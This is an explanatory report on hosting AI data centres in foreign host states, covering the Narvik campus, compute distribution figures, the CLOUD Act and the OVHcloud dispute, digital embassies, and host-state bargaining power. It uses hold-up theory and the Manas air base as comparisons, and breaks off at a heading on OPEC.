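# Hosting critical AI infrastructure in third countries: sovereignty, bargaining and vulnerability

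## What does it mean to host AI infrastructure for another country, and why is it growing?

An AI data centre is a large building, or a campus of them, full of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. People in the field call the chips' computing power "compute". American companies own most of the world's compute and have put some of it in other countries, including Norway, Portugal and the Persian Gulf states. These countries are host states. The data centre is on the host state's land and subject to its laws, but the chips' owner, the company renting them and the people using them may all be elsewhere.

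### What is inside, and what has to be near the user

The chips sit in racks of servers, and fast network links join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. The site also has electrical transformers, cooling plant and backup generators. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing any of these can take a whole cluster offline. The valuable contents are both hardware (the chips) and digital assets: proprietary software, training data, and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it.

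Engineers measure the size of these sites by how much electricity they use. A large one draws 100 megawatts or more, and the biggest now approach or pass a gigawatt, about the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

The chips are used for training and inference. Training produces a model's weights through long runs over huge quantities of data. No customer is waiting during these runs, so the cluster can be almost anywhere with enough power. Inference is running the finished model each time someone sends it a request, so delay matters. According to Brookings, a site close to its users responds faster and spends less on bandwidth. Being close is not strictly required, but these advantages give companies a reason to spread inference across the world that they do not have for training.

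How strong that pull becomes depends on the balance between training and inference, which experts disagree about. The International Energy Agency says AI's energy use has "shifted decisively" towards inference. In 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips and data centres, found the trend unclear because developers may respond to higher demand by training even larger models.

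### One site and its parties

A campus at Kvandal, outside Narvik in Arctic Norway, shows how many parties a single site can involve. Norway is the host state. In 2025 the land belonged to companies under Aker, a Norwegian investment group, according to a merger filing with Konkurransetilsynet (2025), the national competition authority. The developer is Nscale, a London cloud company, which began the project as a joint venture with Aker. Aker then converted its stake in the venture into a stake in Nscale, as Aker (2026) announced in March.

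The operator, which runs the site day to day, is a separate firm called Nordscale Operations. Nscale says that Nscale Norway owns 51 percent of it and Nordkraft, a regional power company, owns 49 percent. The tenant is Microsoft, and Nscale (2026) says it will install more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips for it on the 230-megawatt campus in 2027. Nvidia designs those chips but does not make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all AI computing power relies on chips from one foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The electricity comes from Vattenfall, Sweden's state-owned power company, under a contract that lasts until 2031.

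OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* (2025) presented OpenAI as an initial customer of the Norwegian site, which had a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks with the British company Nscale but never concluded an agreement. Microsoft took the capacity instead, adding to a $6.2 billion commitment it had already made there. A contract between two foreign companies therefore changed the site's most important user.

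Phrases like "Norway's AI capacity" can therefore mislead. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between the territory where a firm has its headquarters and the territory where it produces or operates. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its territory. They add that neither connection alone gives a government control.

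### Where the compute stands and who owns it

The most quoted figures come from lists of known computing clusters. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025 in the United States, 14 percent in China and under 5 percent in the European Union. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. These lists omit unreported clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds.

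A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on tracking chips through customs instead. As of October 2026, it puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries combined. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. China's share of the number of chips is higher, at about 18 percent, because many of its chips are weak.

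Chip smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into the country by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total.

The amount of new compute going outside the United States is growing, but its share of the world total is shrinking. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, by 何's account of the same data. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, new compute outside the United States would nearly double in a year even if its share fell from 28 percent to 22 percent.

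Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their cloud businesses. Their share is close to the 72 percent of compute located in the United States only by coincidence, since they own chips in many countries and other firms own chips in America.

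The companies that use the chips may not own them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use to train and run their models. They rent it from cloud companies, and Epoch attributes the chips to those companies. A model developer can therefore depend on a foreign site without owning anything there.

### Why companies build abroad

Companies often build AI infrastructure in other countries because their customers are there. Microsoft's first commitment at Narvik was meant to serve Europeans, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure*, and Nscale (2026) says the same of a deployment of more than 66,000 chips for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal. Some governments also require certain data to stay in the country, so a company may need a site there to win the business.

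Money is another reason. Several AI developers rely on private capital, and Brookings describes how investors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have used sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure. It adds that both countries offer cheap energy and permissive rules on where to build. Narvik's attractions were hydropower and a cold climate. High energy costs and uncertain regulation can drive a company away, and OpenAI cited both when it paused its British project, which also involved Nscale.

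Phillips-Robins and his co-authors argue that one factor outweighs these differences in cost, namely how soon a site can switch on. Their evidence is a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It adds up costs, taxes and revenues over twelve years, plus a resale value at the end, and discounts the total to the present. In the United States such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and each year of delay takes away about $550 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this with other misfortunes that could befall the same American site:

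| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |

Electricity matters less than many people would guess because chips dominate the budget. In the model's American base case, power costs less than 5 percent of revenue. Computing equipment makes up about 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference.

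A project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE leads the United States by 3.5 percent in overall value, but another year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth.

### How far to trust the model

In this model, a delay mostly postpones income, which accounts for nearly all of the $550 million. At the model's discount rate of about 6 percent a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $570 million less today. A developer that had to pay 10 percent for its capital would lose about 9 percent of the value. According to the paper, a company that trains its AI models sooner also gains customers and better tools for building the next generation. The model leaves out these gains because it takes its revenue from rental prices, so a leading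 developer may well lose more by waiting.

The revenue estimates involve a good deal of guesswork. The model assumes that each chip earns $10 an hour at first, is busy 70 percent of the time, and is replaced after four years by a successor that is about as profitable. It also assumes equal revenue in every country. In a check against the prices Google and Amazon charge, most of the countries fell within a 10 percent band, and South Korea was 23 percent higher. Fairly small differences in what customers pay could reorder the ranking, because a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's lead.

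The building times are even less certain. The US estimate of 24 months is based on twenty projects in Epoch's database, which averaged 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 months for sites on the grid. These averages were raised to 18 and 30 months, because queues have lengthened and the database may favour unusually fast projects, and 24 is the midpoint. The UAE estimate relies heavily on the projected schedule of one unfinished campus, Stargate UAE. A two-month head start can't explain the UAE's whole lead, because a three-month delay reduces the value of an American site by less than 2 percent. Taxes and other costs presumably explain the rest.

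The baseline also leaves out the 2026 war with Iran. In the paper's short-war scenario, the UAE slips 1.7 percent behind the United States, and in a prolonged war it falls to sixth place. The paper says the trends deserve more weight than any particular number, which seems right. The broad result, that months matter more than electricity prices, is more believable than the order of the top five countries.

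### Queues and opposition in the United States

The American figure of 24 months assumes a favourable state such as Texas and counts only the time after a project has its main permits. It leaves out the earlier stage, when local opponents have the most power to stop the project. Residents object to the electricity and water data centres use, to their effect on power bills and to how few jobs they bring. Brookings reports that some counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, that statewide bans are advancing in some legislatures with support from both parties, and that some governors are turning to new taxes on the energy data centres use.

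Projects that get past this still need power. The wait for a grid connection can reach seven years in northern Virginia and is about three in California, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues take from the International Energy Agency and local reporting. Many developers avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, and they expect to do so at about 30 percent of planned American data centres. But turbines are now scarce too, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

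Much of Europe is no better, with waits of up to seven years in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands on the same list. Grid trouble at home therefore gives companies a reason to build only in the few places abroad with power to spare, such as the Nordic countries and the Gulf. The United States still ranks second of ten in the model, so companies are most likely building abroad because they want more capacity than the fast American locations can supply, and want some of it near foreign customers and funding. It is still unclear whether constraints at home will push a large share of the most advanced sites overseas.

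### Commercial hosting and treaty hosting

Everything described so far is commercial hosting, in which a company chooses a country, signs leases and power contracts, and accepts local law as one of the conditions. Governments may be closely involved, as Washington and Abu Dhabi are in the UAE campus, but the site has to make business sense to the firms that pay for it.

Treaty hosting would have a different motive. Under some proposals for an agreement between the United States and China, each side would place data centres in third countries, meaning countries that are not leading AI powers, to reassure the other. Nobody has built such a site. Commercial hosting provides evidence of what a host state can do to a foreign data centre and what it costs a company to leave. It provides much less evidence of whether two rival governments would choose to be exposed to a host state in this way, at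 sites they might never have chosen for their power supply or speed.

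## Who controls a data centre on foreign soil?

No single party controls a data centre that serves another country. The host state governs the land, and the operator's home government can give the operator orders. The chip supplier decides whether to keep supplying the site, and the owner of an AI model decides whether to put the model there. The host can cut off the site's electricity within hours, but it may be unable to read the data on the servers. A foreign court may obtain that data without having any power over the building.

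*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that governments base their claims to authority over data centres mainly on two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Several governments can therefore claim authority over the same data centre. Whether a claim succeeds depends on the government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states.

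### What the host can do

Only the host country can inspect a data centre, search it or seize its equipment, unless it has agreed to share those powers or give them up. A search warrant is an order about a place, and only the authorities of that place can carry it out. Canadian officers who turned up in Paris with a Canadian warrant would probably be arrested for trespassing, according to privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), whose author helps companies respond to police demands for data.

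A host can also order companies on its territory to hand over data. More than 60 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each of them to have a law allowing such orders. The convention makes no exception for data the company stores in another country, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) points out. But an order only works if the company can access the data. At Narvik, the firm that runs the site day to day probably can't read what Microsoft's customers keep there, so a Norwegian court would have to direct its order to Microsoft.

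Electricity and cooling water give the host a cruder kind of control. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. A government that can disconnect a site from the grid can stop it without the tenant's help. On-site generators help only until their fuel runs out, and new fuel has to cross the host's territory. The harm from a cut-off depends on what the site is running. Cruzes rates training as harder to move than inference, because thousands of chips have to run in step at one place. Inference, the work of answering users' requests, can move to another site if the company has spare chips there.

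The host country can block or delay a site through permits before it opens. Of the 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues collected, 12 percent had run into a reported setback. The usual causes were political or regulatory trouble in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips.

A host country that seizes a data centre gets the machines, but not the decryption keys, the software updates or the engineers who keep the cluster running. It can therefore shut down a foreign AI service far more easily than it can take the service over.

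### The operator's home government and the CLOUD Act

The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The American law, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, grew out of a drugs investigation in which prosecutors had a warrant for a Microsoft customer's data stored on a server in Ireland. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the law at the time did not cover data stored abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress amended the law, which now requires a provider to disclose customer data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

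An order for data stored abroad works like this:

1. The court needs jurisdiction over the company. This is easy to establish for a company located in the United States. For a foreign company that serves American customers from abroad, it depends on how extensive its dealings with the country are.
2. Investigators obtain the right legal document. To read stored messages or files they normally need a warrant, and a judge must find probable cause that the account holds evidence of a specific crime. For some content the statute still allows a subpoena or a lesser court order, if the customer receives notice. A subpoena is enough for names, addresses and payment details.
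3. The company must hand over the data if it possesses or controls it. It cannot refuse on the ground that the server is in another country.
4. If the order covers the contents of communications, the company has 14 days to object that disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". It must reasonably believe that the customer is foreign and lives outside the United States. While the court considers the objection, the company has to preserve the data but usually doesn't have to produce it.
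5. The judge may cancel or change the order only if disclosure really would break the foreign law, the customer really is foreign, and the interests of justice favour it. The judge weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the company might face, and whether investigators could get the data some other way, among other factors.

Very few host states benefit from this right to object. A foreign government qualifies only if it has an agreement with Washington under the Act and its own law gives providers similar chances to object. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, according to Lawfare. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) reports that these are the only two agreements and that talks with the European Union and Canada have stalled. For a site in Norway, Portugal or the UAE, a company would have to rely on the older balancing test that American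 courts use when national laws conflict.

Daskal also writes that people have mistaken the Act for a new surveillance power, although it did not change the standards for obtaining an order. The Justice Department says the Act does not permit bulk collection, and lists Norway, Portugal, France and Canada among the countries that claim the same authority over data stored abroad. The Act is a way to get evidence, and nothing in it lets an American court shut down a foreign data centre or decide what its chips compute. The wording looks broad enough to cover model weights that a customer keeps in a cloud account, but investigators would need a case in which those files were evidence.

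Companies can limit what an order yields by letting only the customer hold the encryption keys, so that the provider has nothing readable to hand over. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, points out that this leaves the legal power in place, and that the best protection for very sensitive work is an operator under domestic control. The Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) concludes from Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 that no provider headquartered in the United States can guarantee to keep data beyond American legal process, whatever its contracts promise.

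### Opposite orders from Canada and France

OVHcloud, the largest French cloud company, has been caught between two governments for more than two years. It is based in Roubaix and has a subsidiary in Montreal. In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the group to give the Canadian federal police information about the customers behind four IP addresses, for a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted subscriber details and connection records, not the contents of any messages.

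The Canadian court demanded that OVHcloud hand over the data directly, which French law forbids. A 1968 statute, strengthened in 2022, bars companies from giving economically sensitive information to foreign authorities except through official channels. Offenders face up to six months in prison and a fine of up to €90,000, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*, which draws on the court documents. The French economy ministry warned in two letters that handing the data over directly would be illegal. The justice ministry offered to speed up a request through official channels, and OVHcloud had already preserved the data.

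In September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order anyway. According to privacylawyer.ca, she found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group ran data centres there and presented itself online as one global business. The Canadian subsidiary had once helped police with an IP address in Germany, and she took this as a sign that it had some control over such data. She accepted that the French statute applied, but gave it little weight because France rarely enforces it and she saw no real risk of prosecution. She treated the legal-assistance treaty between Canada and France as optional.

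Privacylawyer.ca argues that the judge was wrong on almost every point. The precedent the judge relied on concerned Craigslist, which had promised in advance to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud refused. A subsidiary doesn't control its parent, and occasional help from the parent doesn't prove that it does. France had also offered to provide the data quickly, so Canada had no need to make anyone break the law. The last point is hard to answer, because the direct order could save the police some time but would get them nothing more.

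OVHcloud asked a higher court to review the decision in October 2025. *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* (Boero, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Canada was threatening to prosecute the company for failing to comply with the 2024 order.

Canada could penalise OVHcloud's subsidiary and data centres on Canadian soil, although it was neither the company's home state nor the host of these servers. Any large market where an operator does business has similar leverage. The ruling is also a warning to host states that hope to protect foreign data by statute. The judge discounted the French law because France hardly ever used it, and the American list of factors also includes the likelihood of penalties. Foreign courts probably won't take a blocking law seriously until it has led to a few prosecutions.

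### How much foreign compute American companies operate

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far the American government might reach through operators. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They reviewed the data by hand, and searched Google and industry databases where Perplexity found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of recorded investment.

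The paper counts a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services from it. By this definition, Microsoft could count as an operator at Narvik even though another firm runs the campus. The broad definition is useful here because the CLOUD Act applies to whoever controls the data.

Most projects don't publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute. Counting projects would give a small server room the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. The choice of measure makes a large difference:

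| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American and Chinese operators rarely work in the same country. Only five countries in the sample have both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

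The paper estimates that Washington could claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. This figure adds the 54 percent located in the United States to 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. The 54 percent comes from a count of large cloud data centres of all kinds. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI compute place 72 percent in the United States and 18 percent outside both it and China. Adding 56 percent of that 18 percent, based on the share for AI projects, brings the total to about 82 percent of AI compute.

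These numbers are rough. The operator is unknown for more than a third of the investment, and American firms account for about 75 percent of the rest. Investment is only a loose measure of compute, since labour costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. Information on Chinese projects is scarce, which may inflate the American share. The search question may also have favoured projects that governments or journalists call "sovereign" over ordinary commercial ones, though it is unclear in which direction that would shift the result.

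The paper's figure of 53 percent for all foreign operators is probably too high. It adds the whole Chinese share to the American one, but most of the Chinese share belongs to firms working inside China. Without them, the total is about 49 percent. The data also ends in 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE. The study can support little more than an estimate of roughly half, with a wide margin of error.

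### Chips, spare parts and updates

Every AI project in the sample whose chips are known used American designs. A country can own the land, the building and the operating company and still depend on the United States for the hardware. Chavez finds the same dependence in the "sovereign AI" packages that the Trump administration offers its partners. The partners would decide how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use, but the advanced chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure would come from the United States or remain under American control. Washington has not guaranteed uninterrupted access to any of them.

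The effect of a supply cutoff depends on what the site was buying. Chips that a company owns outright will normally still work the next day, but some will fail over time, and without spare parts the cluster shrinks. Without software updates, it becomes less secure and may not run newer models well. The Carnegie financial model assumes owners replace their chips after four years, so a supplier that refuses to sell the next generation can leave a site badly out of date within a few years.

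A cloud service can end much faster, because the provider runs it remotely and can close a customer's account. European officials worry about this kind of "kill switch". A supplier can therefore block new capacity and end services it runs itself, but it can usually only speed up the decline of hardware it has already sold.

### The owner of the model

A model's owner has the most control before it sends the weights abroad, because a host cannot run weights it has never received. The owner can keep its newest model at home and send an older one. It can also encrypt the weights stored at the foreign site and keep the keys elsewhere. If relations with the host break down, it can withhold the keys so that the stored copy is unusable.

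This protection has a gap because the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing narrows the gap by using hardware features to hide data from the machine's operator during processing. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) recommends it for sensitive work abroad. If somebody makes a readable copy, the owner can't recall it and can only go to court. Owners of open-weight models, which anyone can download, give up this control from the start. An owner also can't make a host keep a site running. It can only move its work, if it has enough chips elsewhere.

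### Digital embassies

Some hosts agree in advance to give up part of their territorial power. In a digital embassy, also called a data embassy, the host lets a foreign state's data and computing remain under that state's own law. Estonia created the first one after large cyberattacks in 2007 exposed its dependence on digital public services. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep government data and essential registries in a protected facility there, so that it could restore its systems if they failed at home. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

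The Estonian site has the same kind of legal protection as diplomatic premises. This inviolability means that the host's officials may not enter, search or seize anything without the guest's consent. The agreement removes the host's strongest legal powers over the site.

Gulf states have preferred domestic legislation, which is quicker to put in place than a treaty. Bahrain's law allows foreign law to govern designated cloud environments, subject to case-by-case approval. Saudi Arabia has drafted a Global AI Hub Law that defines three types of site. A private hub would be a dedicated facility that operates only under the guest country's law. In an extended hub, an operator or its customers could run workloads under that law, and a virtual hub would allow the same for foreign workloads in a shared data centre. A statute is probably a weaker commitment than a treaty, because the host can amend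 it alone.

The World Economic Forum's framework, published in May 2026 with the consultancy Bain & Company, is a guide for governments that want to negotiate such arrangements. It covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and daily operations. On control, it advises the parties to log every request for access, whether by the host or anyone else, and to rehearse moving the work to another site. It also suggests time-limited protections, so that a surge in the host's own demand doesn't deprive the guest of capacity. The framework isn't binding, and it warns that "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections", because a guest that can't monitor its servers can't know whether the host is honouring the agreement.

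A digital embassy agreement also doesn't bind other countries. If an American cloud company ran the servers, a US court could still order it to produce data from them, and the agreement with the host would give the company at most an argument against the order. Legal immunity doesn't guarantee electricity or replacement chips. If the host breaks the agreement, its police can enter the building long before any tribunal rules.

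The existing examples are also very different from a large AI campus. Estonia's site keeps state records safe, and the Forum describes the newer models as extending protection to computing with non-sensitive data. A government would find it much harder to keep a spare gigawatt of AI chips than to keep another copy of its registries in a second country, which is fairly cheap.

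## How much bargaining power does a host state gain?

A host state usually gains bargaining power once a company has built on its land, because the company can no longer threaten to build somewhere else. The gain depends on how well the company could manage without the site and on what the host still needs from abroad. Scholars developed most of this reasoning for mines, factories and banking networks, and it only partly applies to data centres.

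### Before and after the money is spent

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies, described the "obsolescing bargain", in which a company's original terms go out of date, in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. A mining company that can choose among several countries gets generous terms because each government wants the investment. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the government can demand higher taxes or even seize the business. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of Vernon's work, uses the question "What have you done for me lately?" to describe the host's attitude after the company has arrived.

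*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) adds two factors that speed up the shift in bargaining power. The project may turn out far more profitable than anyone expected, with the profits visibly leaving the country. Local firms may also learn the business well enough to replace the foreign company.

Economists call the general problem hold-up, where one side reopens a bargain after the other has sunk money it can't recover. It arises with what Klein's *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009) calls specific assets, which are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, a profile of the economist who developed much of this theory, gives an example from his fellow Nobel laureate Oliver Hart. Many power companies could build a plant beside a coal mine, so at first they compete. Once one has built there,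 the mine and the plant depend on each other. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

Either side can exploit an investment that the other cannot easily put to another use. In 1919 Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors, and Klein points out that it could not easily have switched that capacity to other carmakers if General Motors had stopped buying. A government that builds a power plant for one AI campus takes a similar risk, because the tenant may leave.

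Investment treaties are one remedy for hold-up. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal explain in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* how a treaty between two states can overcome it by restricting the host's freedom to change an agreed deal. According to Eden, Vernon thought such treaties promised little and were easy to breach. They look even weaker for data centres, because a tribunal may take years to award compensation and the chips lose most of their earning power in about four years.

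### What happened to mines and factories

The best evidence for Vernon's theory is the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, but even then companies differed in how well they protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, another American company, had no domestic allies and got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by enlisting the US government, cancelling new investments and moving their rigs abroad.

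The theory did much worse in manufacturing, especially in high technology. A 1987 study by Stephen Kobrin, which Eden and colleagues review, found signs that these bargains did not obsolesce. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest at the start, when foreign companies wanted access to its market. The companies grew stronger as they became part of the local economy, and the promise of more technology kept the government interested. However, Kobrin measured success by the share of the business the foreign company kept, and a host can leave ownership alone and still raise the price of electricity or demand a share of the chips.

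### Chips that age

Like Vernon's mine, a data centre has land, buildings and a power supply that nobody can move. But most of the money goes on chips and servers, which owners replace every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A government that seizes a copper mine still has the copper ten years later, whereas the chips in a seized data centre lose value and the government needs a foreign supplier to replace them.

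The owner could in theory take its chips elsewhere, as the oil companies did with their rigs. Brookings notes that some data-centre chips are portable enough to smuggle. But the host controls the airports and customs posts, so an owner in a dispute with the host might not be able to get them out.

The host's bargaining power rises and falls over the life of a site. It is greatest just after the owner has installed new chips, because that is when the chips earn the most and the owner has the most to lose. It is weakest when the next generation of chips is due, because the owner can install them in another country. Local firms are unlikely to end this cycle, since they may learn to run the buildings but very few countries could learn to make the chips.

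The supplier's power comes from its place in a network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to develop hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can collect information that passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage.

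Controlling a hub gives a state bargaining power only if the state also has domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. The United States and its allies could spy on the messaging system and exclude countries from it. The United States could also collect information from the internet, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off.

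The United States has both legal authority and a chokepoint in AI chips, because the leading designers are American and export-control law lets it block their sales. A host state has authority over a single data centre, but the work done there can often be moved elsewhere, so the host has a chokepoint only if very few other sites could do the same work.

### What a threat is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with new chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity costs at most about $10 million a month, so a month's interruption would cost the operator about $190 million. If the host normally earns $20 million a month from power sales, taxes and fees, it would lose that income too.

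The operator would rather pay anything up to $190 million than lose the month. A standard bargaining model assumes that both sides are equally patient and that neither has a better option. The host's extra payment is then half the difference between the two losses:

(190 − 20) ÷ 2 = $85 million a month

This is close to a best case for the host. The operator has to believe the threat and expect that paying will keep the site running. It will offer much less if it thinks another demand will follow.

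The payment the host can get shrinks as the chips age. According to the Carnegie paper, monthly revenue could fall into the tens of millions of dollars before the chips are replaced. If it declines steadily to $50 million over four years, the host can get only $10 million a month by the end of that period.

Spare capacity elsewhere reduces the payment further. The table shows the present value of four years of payments, discounted at 6 percent a year, the rate in the Carnegie model.

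| Share of the work the operator can move | Operator's monthly loss, new chips | Host's extra monthly payment, new chips | Extra payments over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $190 million | $85 million | $2.1 billion |
| Half | $95 million | $38 million | $0.8 billion |
| Nine-tenths | $19 million | None | None |

Only idle chips count as spare capacity here, because an operator that rents replacements at the market price keeps its customers but pays about as much for the chips as it earns from them. At the Carnegie model's 70 percent utilisation, three other sites of the same size would together have enough idle time to take on one site's whole load. But they would have trouble handling it at busy hours, and large training runs are harder to move.

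The supplier can respond by refusing to sell the next generation of chips. If the site then closes after four years instead of twelve, the host loses eight years of ordinary income, worth about $1.2 billion today. That is less than the $2.1 billion it could extract when the operator can't move any work, so the host gains by breaking the deal. When the operator can move half the work, the host could extract only $0.8 billion and would do better to honour the deal.

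Future projects matter even more. A second site of the same size would bring the host about $2 billion in ordinary income over twelve years. If the squeeze deters that project, the host ends up worse off even in the case most favourable to it. Eden and colleagues similarly argue that high-technology bargains last because a stream of new investment keeps the host dependent on the company. The prospect of losing future projects may not deter a government that expects to lose office next year.

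The least certain number in the example is the host's $20 million, which varies with local taxes. Halving it would raise the payment only slightly, to $90 million a month, but would also halve what the host loses when the site closes. A company that negotiates very low taxes is therefore less protected in a dispute, because the host has less to lose. India now offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which saves them money but weakens this protection.

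The strength of the supplier's threat also depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the company's biggest problem is electrical power. When companies have more chips than powered buildings to put them in, a host with a working grid connection is hard to replace, and withholding chips from it also hurts the supplier.

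Most host governments could raise electricity prices, require a local partner or ask for some of the computing power without threatening a blackout. In the Carnegie model, a doubled electricity price costs an American site less than a year's delay does. If that holds abroad, an operator would accept a doubled price rather than move and spend a year offline.

### The air base at Manas

Military bases offer well-documented cases of a host raising its price after a foreign tenant moves in. Kyrgyzstan let American forces use Manas airport, near its capital, from December 2001 for the war in Afghanistan. The rent was about $2 million a year at first. In 2005 Uzbekistan expelled the Americans from their other base in Central Asia, and the following year the Kyrgyz government raised the rent to $17.4 million.

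In February 2009 President Kurmanbek Bakiyev announced in Moscow that the American base would close, just as Russia promised Kyrgyzstan about $2 billion in loans and aid. Four months later Bakiyev let it stay open, for $60 million a year in rent and more than $100 million in other payments. The rent had risen about thirtyfold in eight years. It went up once after the United States lost its alternative and again after Russia made a rival offer, as the bargaining model would predict.

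The political scientist Alexander Cooley argues in *Base Politics* (2008) that whether a host reopens these deals depends on how much its government relies on the base politically and whether the country's institutions hold the government to its agreements. Established democracies mostly leave base agreements alone. Democratizing countries are the most likely to contest them, and an agreement with an authoritarian ruler is secure only while the ruler has an interest in keeping it. By this reasoning, a data centre in Norway faces less risk of hold-up than one in a country where a single leader can rewrite the terms. Norway would also find it harder to bargain by threatening hold-up, because its courts and contracts restrain the government.

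Data centres differ from Manas in ways that weaken the host's bargaining position. Manas was valuable because it was close to Afghanistan and few airports could replace it, whereas a training cluster is not tied to one region. Kyrgyzstan also already had the runway, whereas most data-centre hosts need American chips and have to replace them about every four years. A rival bidder would help these hosts less, because China could offer money but would struggle to match the chips.

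More money is also at stake at the 100-megawatt site, where a host might extract $85 million in one month, compared with $60 million in annual rent at Manas. The United States paid that rent out of a war budget and left in 2014 as it withdrew from Afghanistan. A company has to earn back what it pays the host, and it will stop replacing chips at a site that no longer makes enough money.

### The comparison with OPEC

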